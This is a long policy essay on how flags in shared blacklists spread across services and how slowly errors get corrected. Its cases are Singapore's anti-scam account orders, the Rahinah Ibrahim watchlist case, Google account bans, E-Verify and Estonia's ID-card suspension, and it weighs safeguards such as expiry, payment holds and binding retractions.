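Until recently, banks and phone companies followed the framework voluntarily or because their own regulators required it. Parliament changed that on 9 September 2026 with a law that passed unanimously, according to AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities* (2026). The law gives the police two new powers over accounts and services.

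A *service limitation order* makes a company restrict its services to a named person for up to three years. An *account disabling order* makes it shut an account for up to 30 days, which can be extended once by another 30. The disabling order can name the account, or it can describe warning signs and require the company to disable every account that shows them. An order based on warning signs could spread a detector's errors quickly, because it would flag people whom no officer has reviewed individually.

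For both orders, the police need only suspect, or have reason to believe, that someone will use the account or service for a scam. In *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, Goh Pei Ming (2026), the minister in charge of the bill, acknowledged that the threshold for disabling an account is lower than in existing criminal procedure, but argued that police must be able to act before any money moves. He promised that they would use service limits only on people who already qualify under the framework, a narrower group than the law's wording allows.

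Anyone affected by an order can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, who may pass the case to a superintendent. The order stays in force during the appeal, and the decision is final. One MP suggested an appeal body outside the police. The government had not set a deadline for appeals when the law passed, but said it would announce one before using the orders.

A person under a service limit can still bank at a counter and receive wages. Someone with a disabled account must apply to the police for a "reasonable amount" to live on, and apply again for rent or utilities. The minister pointed out that the money in a mule's account may belong to a victim, but an innocent person with only one account may also have to apply to the police for money to buy groceries.

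From October 2026, Singapore's local banks were also due to offer a basic account to nearly every citizen or permanent resident who has lost their bank account. The major retail banks offered close to 8,300 such accounts in 2025. Opposition MP Fadli Fawzi (2026), in *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, asked the government to cover foreign workers on work passes too, and wanted banks to release small sums from frozen accounts automatically.

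He also pointed to an older police power, section 35 of the criminal procedure code, which lets an inspector freeze an account with no maximum period, automatic review or appeal. The holder has to ask a court for living expenses. He said the police's anti-scam command froze more than 15,000 accounts in 2025. The new limits will protect few people if police keep using section 35 for most freezes.

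### Where Singapore's flags can travel next

The police are building the National Scams List, a shared platform that circulates suspects' identities, bank accounts, phone lines and online accounts among agencies and companies (Sun, 2026, *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*). In a closing speech, Goh described how one disabled account could lead to many more. The police tell other companies about the account, each company looks for linked accounts among its own customers, and the police pass on what the companies find. In a trial with banks, each account the police shared led the banks to about one more that nobody had reported.

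Companies can block accounts without waiting for an order. If a bank acts in good faith and with reasonable care on a name the police have shared, the law protects it from being sued for blocking the account for up to 30 days. The police will not tell people that their details have been shared, since a warning could alert real scammers. A company that blocks an account on its own initiative also decides whether to restore it. An honest customer could therefore lose several accounts through separate voluntary decisions, with no single order to appeal against.

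The minister agreed that wrong information needs to be corrected quickly at every institution that has received it, and said the government would work out how to do this with the companies. In *Speech by He Ting Ru On Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (He, 2026), another opposition MP asked for annual figures on orders, appeals and errors. The government said it would consider publishing statistics on orders and appeals.

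In the same debate, the minister defended the accuracy of the program that issues blocking orders against scam websites. He said that only six of the more than 70,000 orders in 2026 had led to a request for reconsideration. That is weak evidence of accuracy because a website owner abroad may not know how to object, and the figure doesn't measure the error rate for people.

### Whether restrictions across sectors work

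Singapore has the clearest argument for cross-sector blacklists. Scammers usually need a way to reach the victim and a way to collect the money, so barring a known mule from both phone lines and online banking removes the tools of the offence. The minister described a woman who received a warning in 2024 for lending her bank account to scammers, and then let them use her accounts at two other banks. A ban at one bank would not have stopped her, so her case supports sharing flags between banks more than it supports restricting her phone access. For phones, the police reported in 2025 that nearly 15 per cent of the subscribers who let scammers use their lines were repeat offenders.

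The restriction's effect is limited because about 85 per cent were not repeat offenders, and a restriction that starts after someone is caught can prevent a first offence only by deterring it.

The timing of the fall in scams does not settle the question. These figures for the first half of each year come from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026):

| First half of | Scam cases | Losses (S$ million) |
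|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13,576 | 342.1 |
| 2023 | 22,853 | 309.4 |
| 2024 | 26,563 | 522.4 |
| 2025 | 19,644 | 500.2 |
| 2026 | 16,821 | 410.6 |

Cases fell by 26 per cent in the year before the framework began and by 14 per cent in the year after. Losses fell by 4 per cent in the earlier year and 18 per cent in the later one. But the loss figure for early 2025 has grown since the police first published it, from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million. If the 2026 figure later grows in the same proportion, the fall in losses will be about 10 per cent.

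Several other measures started at nearly the same time. Banks began to block or hold suspicious transfers that would drain an account, courts could sentence mules to caning, phone companies limited each customer to ten SIM cards, and the government ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonators. The police credit "multiple factors".

The results also vary by type of scam. Cases that began with a phone call fell by 49 per cent, as we would expect if scammers had trouble getting local lines, though the police also see scammers moving to online platforms. Online shopping scams rose by 19 per cent and business email fraud by 68 per cent. Those scammers also need accounts to receive money, so a general shortage of mules should have made their work harder.

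In January 2026 the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, reported positive early results on reoffending but said the government needed more time to judge. A fairer test would compare reoffending among mules whose restrictions covered only banking, only phone service, or both. Singapore has not published such a comparison, and its figures do not show whether restricting people across sectors contributed to the fall in scams.

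The Chinese evidence has a similar weakness. By the end of 2018, the courts credited the defaulter list with getting about 3.5 million people to pay what they owed. Some would have paid anyway, and over the same years the courts linked their systems to the banks so they could find and seize debtors' money directly. The flight ban is at least related to the offence, because a debtor who can afford to fly may have the money to pay.

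The Russian restrictions on property and driving have no such connection to military service and are meant to pressure men into reporting. The August border figures show only that the travel ban stops some men from leaving, not whether more men report for duty.

### The systems compared

| System | Trigger | Services restricted | Duration | Appeal | Service floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, court defaulters | Defying a judgment, for example by refusing to pay | Flights, fast trains, luxury spending, loans, senior posts | Usually two years; until payment for simple refusal | Same court, then a higher one; entry stays in force | Slower trains, money for basic needs, emergency travel with permission |
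| China, phone and bank fraud | A conviction, or a police finding of supplying lines or accounts | Online payments, new accounts and phone lines, credit | Two or three years | Police | Counter banking and one phone line |
| Russia, draft register | A posted summons; more restrictions after failing to report | Leaving the country, then driving, property, loans and business registration | Until the man reports | Court, though only reporting in person reliably lifts the ban | None guaranteed; existing accounts, wages and phones are not on the list |
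| Singapore, service limits | Action for mule offences, or an investigation with a risk of repetition | Online banking, cards, cash machines, new phone lines, some Singpass uses | Usually one year, at most three | Commissioner of Police; order stays in force | Branch banking, incoming wages, essential public services |
| Singapore, disabled accounts | Suspicion that someone will use the account for a scam | The bank, phone or online account concerned | 30 days, extendable once by up to 30 | Commissioner of Police; order stays in force | Living expenses, if the police approve |

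## Why exclusion outlasts the error

Singapore's minister promised to work out how to correct wrong information at every institution that had received it. In 2014 an American judge ordered government agencies to make such corrections for one woman, nine years after her arrest at an airport. A person made the original mistake, but linked databases spread her record systematically.

### How Rahinah Ibrahim got onto the no-fly list

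In November 2004, FBI agent Kevin Kelley filled in a watchlist form about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect studying for a doctorate at Stanford University. The form's instructions were to tick the lists that should *not* include her, but he ticked the ones he wanted her on. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014), Judge William Alsup accepted that this was an honest mistake.

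| List | Main user | What Kelley intended | What his form did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-fly list | Airlines and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Leave her off | Put her on |
| Interagency Border Inspection System (IBIS) | Department of Homeland Security | Leave her off | Put her on |
| Selectee list, for extra airport screening | TSA | Put her on | Left her off |
| CLASS, for visa and passport checks | State Department | Put her on | Left her off |
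| TUSCAN | Canada | Put her on | Left her off |
| TACTICS | Australia | Put her on | Left her off |

The Terrorist Screening Database, a central record run by a multi-agency centre under the FBI, supplies entries to all six lists. It also supplies the Known and Suspected Terrorist File and TECS, another homeland security database. When an agent nominates someone, the central database exports the entry to each selected list.

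On 2 January 2005, Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport on her way to present her research in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the no-fly list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials took her off the list almost at once, and she flew the next day.

However, that correction covered only one list. According to the trial findings reprinted with the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019), she remained in the central database and on the selectee and CLASS lists, although Kelley's form should have kept her off both.

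On 3 January a State Department official emailed a colleague about a stack of visas awaiting revocation, including Ibrahim's. The files contained almost no evidence against the holders. The official would have had to contact each FBI agent individually to learn why the holders were under investigation, so the office decided to treat an open investigation as sufficient grounds for revocation. It revoked Ibrahim's visa on 31 January. She found out in March, when she could not board her flight back from Kuala Lumpur. Another official had described the approach as "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa.

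The department then entered a warning in CLASS for any officer handling a future application from her. The FBI's suspicion had led to a revocation, and the revocation to a new flag, which could remain even if someone removed the original entry.

It is unclear how much of this followed from the wrongly ticked boxes. Kelley did mean to put Ibrahim in the central database, and the visa office acted on the open investigation, not on the no-fly list. Just Security's *A Terrorist Watchlist Error Revealed*, written by an expert witness for Ibrahim, says the court found that the mistake had influenced the revocation. The judge was more cautious, writing that Ibrahim reasonably suspected a connection, "whether true or not".

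### What the judge ordered, and what he left open

Over the next few years, officials removed Ibrahim from the central database, put her back and removed her again. In October 2009 they restored her entry under a secret exception to their usual standard of suspicion. Kelley did not learn that he had misread the form until September 2013, more than eight years after the mistake, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath. At the trial that December, the government conceded that she had never been a threat to national security.

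In January 2014 Alsup ruled that the government had denied her due process. He compared adverse information in the central database to "a bad credit report that will never go away". Correcting that database would not automatically erase data it had already exported, so an agency such as the State Department might still hold the old entry. He ordered the government to:

- search all its terrorist watchlists and related records for entries about her
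- delete the mistaken 2004 designations, or add a correction in the same paragraph
- file sworn statements by 15 April 2014 describing what officials had done for each list

The "same paragraph" rule matters because an official who finds an old entry may never open a separate file containing the correction. When the government said it had already fixed the mistake, Alsup replied that, if so, checking again would do no harm.

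Alsup also ordered officials to tell Ibrahim that she had been off the no-fly list since 2005, but this did not get her back into the United States. The State Department had refused her new visas in 2009 and 2013, and Alsup rejected her challenge to those refusals. Both relied on classified information unrelated to Kelley's form, and he found that this information, if accurate, justified them. He did require the government to name the specific legal ground and tell her she could apply for a waiver.

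The ruling left the government free to list people without warning them, because advance notice would help real terrorists. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Public Notice and Summary of Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) explains that a court can act only after a listing has had a concrete effect, such as someone being refused boarding on a flight. Alsup did not decide whether people the government lists deliberately, using secret evidence, have a right to see that evidence or a summary of it. Those cases are harder than Ibrahim's, in which the government admitted its mistake.

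### Why corrections take so long

Ibrahim's experience points to five causes of delay: no notice, no stated reason, no one responsible for correcting the error, copies of the flag in other systems, and appeals that require the blocked credential.

People cannot challenge a flag they do not know about. Ibrahim learned of her listing at an airline counter, and of her visa's revocation more than a month after it happened. Secrecy may be justified during an investigation, but it has less value once a refusal has alerted the person.

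A refusal without a reason leaves the person guessing what evidence to send. In March 2005 Ibrahim submitted a form asking the TSA to review her records. The reply said that the agency had modified records "where it has been determined that a correction to records is warranted". It did not say whether hers were among them, so she could not tell whether her request had succeeded or whether she had been on a list at all.

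It was also nobody's job to follow the error from one office to the next. Kelley supplied the information, the screening centre stored it and the State Department acted on it. Even the centre's redress unit, which reviews complaints, does no fieldwork. It relies on existing records and may or may not contact the agency that nominated the person. If those records repeat the original mistake, the review can easily confirm it.

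Downstream copies prolong the problem because each holder has to find and correct its own copy, and often nobody sends a retraction. Ibrahim had also lost the visa she needed to attend her own trial. Her daughter, an American citizen who was due to testify, was also stopped from boarding. US customs officials saw within six minutes that the daughter appeared to be a citizen and corrected her record the next day, but by then she had missed her flight.

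### The father who lost his Google account

Private companies can cause the same delays. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, identified only as Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a medical consultation. Two days later Google disabled his account over suspected child sexual abuse. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reports that he explained the medical problem and asked for a review, but Google refused.

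Mark lost his email, contacts and stored photos. He also lost his phone number, because his phone service was Google Fi. SiliconANGLE (2022) reports that he had linked the number to other accounts, so he could no longer receive their login codes.

Google's report had also led the San Francisco police to open their own case. They obtained search warrants that February, and Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark sent this finding to Google and appealed again, but the finding did not oblige Google to reverse its decision. Google refused to restore the account and later deleted it.

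Such a mistake could spread to other companies. Google shares digital fingerprints of illegal images with an industry database that other companies use, and takes part in a programme for exchanging warning signals, which may include personal data. There is no sign that Mark's photos spread this way, but if the fingerprint of a wrongly classified photo were shared, restoring one account would not remove that fingerprint from other companies' systems.

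### Whether Google's appeals have improved

*Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* (child sexual abuse material) reported in December 2022 that users could now give more context when they appealed (Hill, 2022). Google's current rules allow two appeals, and a reviewer considers any new information in the second. Google says that people check all newly identified abuse images before it acts, and that it may give a warning or restrict some services instead of disabling the whole account.

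These rules are better than a refusal with no chance to explain, but they might not have saved Mark's account. He had already appealed twice, first with an explanation and then with a police finding. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* reports that human moderators had also reviewed the photos and judged that they broke Google's rules. Hill told the site that neither Mark nor a second father in a similar case ever got his account back, though one of them recovered some data that Google had given to the police.

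Google's *Your account is disabled* tells users to appeal by signing in to the disabled account and selecting "Start Appeal". Google evidently lets them in far enough to do this, but someone whose login codes go to a closed Google Fi number could have trouble signing in. Users whose accounts Google disables for child abuse material may also be unable to download their data, which could include the messages to a doctor that would explain a photo. People in the European Union may have other ways to resolve a dispute.

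Context can matter even when the software flags a file correctly. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. Google suspended his accounts, and his report to a child safety organisation eventually led to the dataset's removal.

Press attention has sometimes worked better than the official route. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), on Michael Tsai's blog, describes a Colorado mother who spent weeks working out that she had lost her account because her nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. Google restored the account after four months, once The New York Times had asked about it, but did not tell her. Later in 2023, after Google had changed its appeals process, NZ Herald reported a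 similar case involving a video a seven-year-old had made of his bottom. His mother's appeals failed for more than a month, and Google restored her account a day after a reporter asked.

Meta has had the same problem. ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored* describes a designer who appealed a ban and was permanently banned within 20 or 30 minutes. A fast appeal can therefore be as useless as a slow one if the reviewer doesn't consider new evidence.

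We can't tell from these cases how often appeals succeed, because people whose accounts Google or Meta restores promptly have little reason to contact a journalist. But many people are at risk. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. If one in a thousand of those decisions had been wrong, and each error had taken four months to reverse, 270 people would together have spent about 90 years without their accounts.

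### How long redress takes

The waits in documented cases range from a day to almost eight years.

| Case | Start and end | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim's daughter, 2013 | Flag to corrected record | One day | Missed flight |
| Mother in the 2023 Google case | Appeals to restoration | Over a month | Account restored after a reporter asked |
| US death entries for immigrants, 2025 | False entry to reversal | About two months for most | "Unverified" status |
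| Mother in Colorado, 2022 | Loss to restoration | Four months | Account restored after a newspaper asked |
| Ibrahim, central database, 2006 | Internal removal request to removal | 220 days | Back in the database within six months |
| Ibrahim, TSA form, 2005–06 | Form to reply | 342 days | No clear answer |
| Ibrahim, lawsuit, 2006–14 | Filing to judgment | Almost eight years | Sworn search of all lists |

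Reporters and courts tend to see the difficult cases, so typical waits may be shorter. The 220 days are still striking because an official had already asked colleagues to remove Ibrahim from every watchlist, saying her case was closed and she had no link to terrorism.

Lawsuits are also expensive. Mark considered suing Google but decided it was probably not worth $7,000. Ibrahim's lawyers did not charge her and later sought $3.9 million from the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* reports that the trial court awarded them about $455,000. The Ninth Circuit overturned the award as too low. The government settled for an undisclosed sum in December 2020, according to Papers, Please!'s *Lawyers who challenged “no-fly” order finally get paid* (2020), but Ibrahim still could not enter the United States.

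A 2007 Justice Department audit, which Alsup cited, covers 388 watchlist complaints that the screening centre closed between January 2005 and February 2007. In 20 per cent of them, or about 78, the centre had to remove the person from the watchlist. Another 13 per cent came from people whom officials had confused with someone on it. People with wrong entries are probably more likely to complain, so these figures are not error rates for the whole watchlist.

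The centre found far more unnecessary entries when it reviewed the no-fly list without waiting for people to discover they were listed and complain. Between July 2006 and January 2007 it checked all 71,872 records and removed 37,642, leaving 34,230. Some of the people removed may have stayed on other lists, and some removals may not have corrected mistakes.

### Why the slowest cases do most of the harm

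The time a person stays excluded has three parts, which may overlap:

total delay = time to discover the flag + time to win the appeal + time to clear the copies

A faster appeals office shortens only the time between discovering a flag and winning the appeal. If someone takes 60 days to discover a flag, 10 days to win an appeal and 30 days to clear the copies, halving the appeal time reduces the total from 100 days to 95.

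Measured in service-days, halving the average delay reduces the total harm as much as halving the number of false flags does.

A target for quick decisions can hide where that harm falls. Suppose that 100 people each lose four services because of false flags. An agency clears 90 of them in five days, and the other ten wait 342 days, as Ibrahim did for her letter:

| Group | People | Days each | Service-days |
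|---|---|---|---|
| Quick cases | 90 | 5 | 1,800 |
| Slow cases | 10 | 342 | 13,680 |
| Total | 100 | | 15,480 |

The slowest 10 per cent of cases account for 88 per cent of the harm, even though the agency could truthfully report that it resolves the other 90 per cent within five days. Clearing the slow cases in 60 days would save 11,280 service-days, compared with 1,440 from clearing the quick ones in one day instead of five.

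Delay can also make a temporary loss permanent. Google still had Mark's photos of his son's first years when the police cleared him, and could have returned them. Once it deleted the account, a successful appeal could no longer guarantee that he would get them back.

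## Technical and procedural circuit breakers

A circuit breaker acts before a flag has spread or taken effect, while faster appeals help people who have already lost their services. Most of the flags discussed in this section are errors or lawful protective measures. Breakers give much less protection when a government deliberately uses an identity system against a group, because the officials who raise the flags can often switch off the breakers too.

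| Device | What it stops | Main cost | How a fraudster could exploit it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting a flag to one service | Spread to unrelated services | Other services get no warning | Try the next service | Separate identifiers exist; effect on wrong refusals unmeasured |
| Suspension before revocation | A mistake becoming permanent | A thief may regain access | Talk a help desk into lifting it | Used on 760,000 Estonian ID cards |
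| Independent confirmation | Flags that rest on one bad record | Staff time, and some missed fraud | Prepare the records that the second check uses | Estimated for E-Verify; used for British child benefit |
| Waiting period with notice | Refusals the person could easily disprove | Offenders keep the service for longer | Use the time to move money | Used in E-Verify and for British child benefit |
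| Automatic expiry | Flags that nobody removes | Staff must renew correct flags | Wait | Limits of years are in use; the ten-day limit below is hypothetical |
| Halt when flags surge | Faulty batches of data | Delays correct flags too | Trigger the halt, or stay just below the limit | E-Verify improvised one in 2025; the automatic version is a proposal |
| Binding retraction | Outdated copies | Someone must record every recipient | Forge a retraction | A court ordered one for Rahinah Ibrahim; the general version is a proposal |
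| Second credential or offline route | Complete lockout | Two systems to run and protect | Attack the weaker one | Worked only partly in Estonia |
| Service floor | Loss of wages and cash | Some stolen money may escape | Collect the minimum from many accounts | Used in Singapore and China; effect unmeasured |

### Keeping a flag where it started

In the four-service example, one flag caused a person to lose 99 service-days on average. If the bank had raised the flag and no other service had acted on it, the person would have lost 30.

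A country can limit how far a flag spreads by giving each sector its own identifier. A registry could also attach a purpose to each flag, so that one marked "no new loans" goes only to lenders. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025) recommends making a system no broader than its purpose requires, for example by using a temporary identity that works in only one situation. The researchers, who work at Google, based this advice on 37 real and fictional products and tried it out in ten product reviews, but did not measure whether it reduced wrongful exclusion.

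Separate checks give fraudsters more chances, so one compromise is for other banks to treat the flag only as a reason to ask for more proof. Letting users opt out of sharing warnings about their accounts also limits the spread, but a hijacker would want to opt out too.

When a flag has to disable the credential itself, suspension is the safer first step because the holder can get the same credential back. But thieves can also try to restore it. Woodruff and colleagues warn that account recovery often relies on weaker evidence than the original login, and advise requiring evidence that is at least as strong. An owner who has lost her phone may then struggle to pass the stricter test.

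### Asking a second source

The fraud detector in the earlier example flagged 294,750 accounts, and only about 15 per cent of those flags were correct. Suppose that other services may not act on a flag until a second check confirms it. The second check catches 90 per cent of the true cases and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false ones:

- 40,500 true flags confirmed (90 per cent of 45,000)
- about 12,490 false flags confirmed (5 per cent of 249,750)

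About 76 per cent of the confirmed flags are correct, and some 237,000 honest customers avoid the consequences. But the second check also clears 4,500 fraudulent accounts.

This gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both read the same faulty data in the same way, the second confirms every flag, including all 249,750 false ones, and the share of correct flags stays at 15 per cent.

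Even partial overlap between the two checks makes the second much less useful. Suppose that half of the false flags come from faulty records that both checks use. The second check then confirms all 124,875 of these false flags and 5 per cent of the other half, or about 6,240. It also confirms 40,500 true flags, so only about 24 per cent of the confirmed flags are correct.

In the British child benefit case, the temporary staff had little besides the same travel data. Payroll records were a separate source, but a fraudster who knows about such a source can prepare for it, for example by arranging a small sham wage.

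### How E-Verify delays a refusal

E-Verify is an online system that American employers use to check whether new employees may work in the country. It enforces a lawful restriction, but it sometimes flags people who are allowed to work. The Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification* says 14 per cent of employers take part, while The Independent puts the share at about a fifth, using a lower count of employers. A check works as follows:

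1. Within three working days of the hire, the employer enters details such as the worker's name, birth date and Social Security number.
2. The system compares them with Social Security records and, for non-citizens and some naturalised citizens, with immigration records.
3. If the immigration records do not match, staff at US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) search further before anyone receives a flag.
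4. If they cannot confirm the worker's status, the employer receives a "tentative nonconfirmation", or provisional mismatch. According to the E-Verify user manual, the employer must tell the worker and allow them to act on it.
5. The worker has eight working days to contest the mismatch with the relevant agency.
6. If the worker does not contest it, or contests it and loses, the system issues a final refusal. The employer may then dismiss the worker, and risks a penalty by keeping them.

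The employer learns of the flag at once but, until the final refusal, may not dismiss a worker who is contesting the mismatch, withhold pay or work, or delay training. *Statement of Jessie Hahn* (Hahn, 2025), testimony to Congress from a lawyer whose organisation opposes expanding E-Verify, describes this rule.

### How often E-Verify is wrong

The best accuracy figures for E-Verify date from the 2009 fiscal year. The research company Westat studied 8.2 million checks from that year for the government, and its *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012) estimates that 0.3 per cent of authorised workers first received a mismatch and that about 94 per cent of final refusals were correct.

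USCIS's *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* reports that about 191,000 workers received a final refusal. Between 12,000 and 15,000 of them were legally allowed to work, depending on the published figure used. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2019) puts these wrong refusals at about 0.15 per cent of all checks.

E-Verify's final refusals were much more reliable than the fraud detector's flags, partly because the base rate was higher. *Employment Verification*, a 2010 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, cites an estimate that 6.2 per cent of workers checked in spring 2008 were unauthorised. In the fraud example, only 0.1 per cent of accounts were fraudulent.

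The extra search by USCIS staff also helped. Staff could search up to 12 government databases, so they often had evidence that the automatic comparison lacked. Westat estimated that 90 per cent of final refusals in the cases USCIS handled were correct, and that only 58 per cent would have been correct without the search. These estimates come from a statistical model rather than a trial, but the search is a real counterpart to the second check in the fraud example.

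Westat estimates that almost 99 per cent of final refusals would have been correct if employers had told every worker about the mismatch and explained how to contest it. Employers could therefore have prevented most of the wrong refusals, even with the same faulty records.

Among people allowed to work, 0.2 per cent of citizens received an erroneous mismatch, compared with 0.7 per cent of permanent residents and 4.2 per cent of other non-citizens. Some new arrivals' records took weeks to reach the databases. Citizens born abroad also had trouble, because the Social Security Administration does not learn that someone has naturalised unless that person reports it.

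Hahn says that error rates have fallen since the study but that no current independent figures are available. Jenks (2025), in *Testimony of Rosemary Jenks*, gives the official outcomes for fiscal year 2024. The system checked about 43.5 million workers and confirmed 98.3 per cent of them almost instantly. The rest received a mismatch:

| What happened after the mismatch | Workers | Share |
|---|---|---|
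| Cleared to work | 72,121 | 10% |
| Mismatch not contested | 234,660 | 32% |
| Found unauthorised | 7,323 | 1% |
| Unresolved or still in process | 414,966 | 57% |

Jenks, who wants E-Verify to be compulsory, says an uncontested mismatch generally means that the worker was unauthorised. That is probably often true, but a mismatch also goes uncontested when the worker never hears about it. In cases with a clear decision, 91 per cent of workers were allowed to work, though people with valid papers are more likely to contest. The error rate cannot be calculated from these figures because 57 per cent of cases were unresolved.

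### Employers who ignore the waiting period

Westat's *Findings of the E-Verify User Survey* (2014) reports answers from 2,819 employers. Among those that had received mismatches, 15 per cent said they restricted a worker's assignments until the system cleared the worker, 11 per cent delayed training and 1 per cent reduced pay. Fewer than 1 per cent admitted dismissing workers without telling them about the mismatch.

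Employers have a reason to understate such conduct. According to Hahn, the official accuracy estimates assume that only 70 per cent of workers receive proper notice. If that is roughly right, far more workers lose the chance to object than the employers' answers suggest.

Enforcement was weak when GAO examined it. USCIS could remove an employer from E-Verify for misuse but had never done so, and it had no power to impose fines. Workers whose employers broke the rules had no remedy under federal law. To find out which immigration record had caused a mismatch, a worker had to file a privacy request. These requests took about 104 days on average, but the worker had only eight working days to contest the mismatch.

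Hahn told Congress in 2025 that workers still had no formal appeal after a final refusal. An uncorrected record can also cause another mismatch at the worker's next job. Westat had recommended not flagging workers again for a problem they had already resolved. It also proposed giving new arrivals provisional approval while their records were being updated.

An automatic recheck worked well as a safeguard. Social Security staff often forgot to record that a worker had resolved a mismatch, so the system checked some cases again just before issuing a final refusal. This cleared 4,628 workers, 60 per cent of those who successfully contested a Social Security mismatch. Westat wanted the system to recheck every unresolved case.

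The waiting period weakens enforcement only slightly, because an unauthorised worker who contests a mismatch usually gains a few weeks at most. Borrowed identities weaken it much more. GAO cites an estimate that slightly more than half of unauthorised workers passed the check in 2008. Immigration officials also told GAO that some employers steered workers towards driving licences, which did not trigger a photo comparison. The homeland security department's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2021) found that E-Verify had approved about 280,000 non-citizens in 2019 without comparing photos. A shorter waiting period would have caught none of these people, because the system had not flagged them.

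### Holding a payment without excluding the customer

A wait of eight working days may suit a decision about a job, but stolen money can leave an account in seconds. That speed is a good reason to stop a suspicious payment immediately, but not to close the account for a month.

Suppose the bank in the fraud example blocks all 294,750 flagged accounts for one day while the second check runs. It then closes only the confirmed accounts, each for 30 days. The honest customers lose:

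- about 7.5 million service-days if the bank closes every flagged account for 30 days
- about 620,000 service-days if it uses the one-day hold and closes only the confirmed accounts

The second approach reduces the harm to honest customers by about 92 per cent and stops the money just as quickly. If the flags arrived evenly over a year, the bank would have to check about 800 accounts a day. The bank would still release the 4,500 fraudulent accounts that the second check missed.

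Holding only the suspicious payment would do even less harm, because the customer could still use the rest of the account. Brazil's 72-hour hold on incoming payments works this way, as do the Indian court orders that limit a freeze to the disputed sum.

Even a short hold can make someone miss a house purchase or leave a traveller stranded. A dishonest competitor could also repeatedly report a shop's payments as fraud, turning one-day holds into a long exclusion. A bank would therefore need a limit on consecutive holds that it could exceed only with new evidence.

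### Letting a flag expire

If the flag in the four-service example expired after ten days and every service then restored access, the losses would be:

| Service | Probability of refusal | Service-days before | Service-days with expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1.0 | 30 | 10 |
| Phone | 0.5 | 15 | 5 |
| Transport | 0.2 | 6 | 2 |
| Job | 0.8 | 48 | 8 |
| Total | | 99 | 25 |

This assumes the employer keeps the job open. If the employer hires someone else and the woman still needs 60 days to find work, the total falls only to 65.

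When flags expire, the agency has to renew a flag it still has good evidence for, instead of the flagged person having to get it removed. Automatic renewal would defeat this purpose. A fraudster can wait out a ten-day flag, so a short limit suits an unconfirmed suspicion better than a proven fraud. Expiry also depends on every recipient respecting the end date.

### Stopping a surge

A sudden rise in flags can come from a wave of fraud or a faulty batch of data. If the data is faulty, a halt could protect thousands of people before any of them has to appeal.

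E-Verify had to improvise a circuit breaker in 2025. An alert from E-Verify described a technical fault affecting Social Security mismatches referred between 9 April and 5 May. Some workers may have received final refusals even though they had visited a Social Security office to resolve the mismatch. *E‑Verify Alert Regarding Mismatch Case Issue* (2025), which the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA) posted on 19 May, told employers not to dismiss anyone because of those refusals. Some employers may already have dismissed workers by then.

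An automatic halt could act sooner. If a registry normally raises 400 flags a day and the flags are independent, the daily number will typically vary by about 20, so 500 would be very unusual. Real flags tend to arrive in clusters, so the registry would need a higher limit for triggering the halt.

A limit on the total can also miss a serious problem. The Social Security Administration receives about 8,200 death reports on an average day. Adding the 6,000 living immigrants in one day would have raised the total by about three-quarters, so a limit of twice the normal number would not have stopped them. Counting entries by source would have revealed the anomaly, because all 6,000 came from one department's request. But the agency had already overruled its own staff and could presumably have overruled an automatic halt, so someone outside the agency would need the power to keep the halt in place.

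Fraudsters could flood the system with obvious fakes to trigger a halt, then use the pause to open accounts. To prevent this, a registry could let new flags delay new accounts but not close existing ones.

### Retractions that every recipient must obey

Suppose four services each hold a copy of a false flag, and each has a 90 per cent chance of acting on a retraction. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four clear the person is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so about one person in three would remain blocked by at least one service.

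A binding system would give each flag its own number and keep a list of everyone who received it. Each recipient would have to delete its copy, pass the retraction on to anyone it had told, and confirm that it had done both. The sender could then follow up with those that had not replied. Only a law or a contract could impose these duties.

The list of recipients would be sensitive, because it could reveal where someone banks and works. A fraudster might also forge a retraction, so recipients would need to verify who sent it.

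GAO found that USCIS lacked this kind of authority. When USCIS staff traced a mismatch to another agency's database, they could report the error, but the other agency decided whether to correct it.

### When Estonia suspended its ID cards

In 2017 Estonia had to switch off the electronic functions of more than half its ID cards because of the flaw mentioned earlier. Someone with enough computing power could have worked out a card's secret key and impersonated its owner. Estonia did this to protect cardholders, not because it suspected them of anything.

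The main dates come from RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) and RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), both from the state's Information System Authority:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August 2017 | Researchers tell the authority about the flaw |
| 25 October | A software repair is ready |
| 31 October | The main renewal effort begins, online and at police offices |
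| 3 November | The police suspend the certificates of 760,000 cards |
| 31 March 2018 | Renewal ends, with 494,000 cards repaired |
| 1 April | Nearly 300,000 unrepaired cards lose their certificates permanently |

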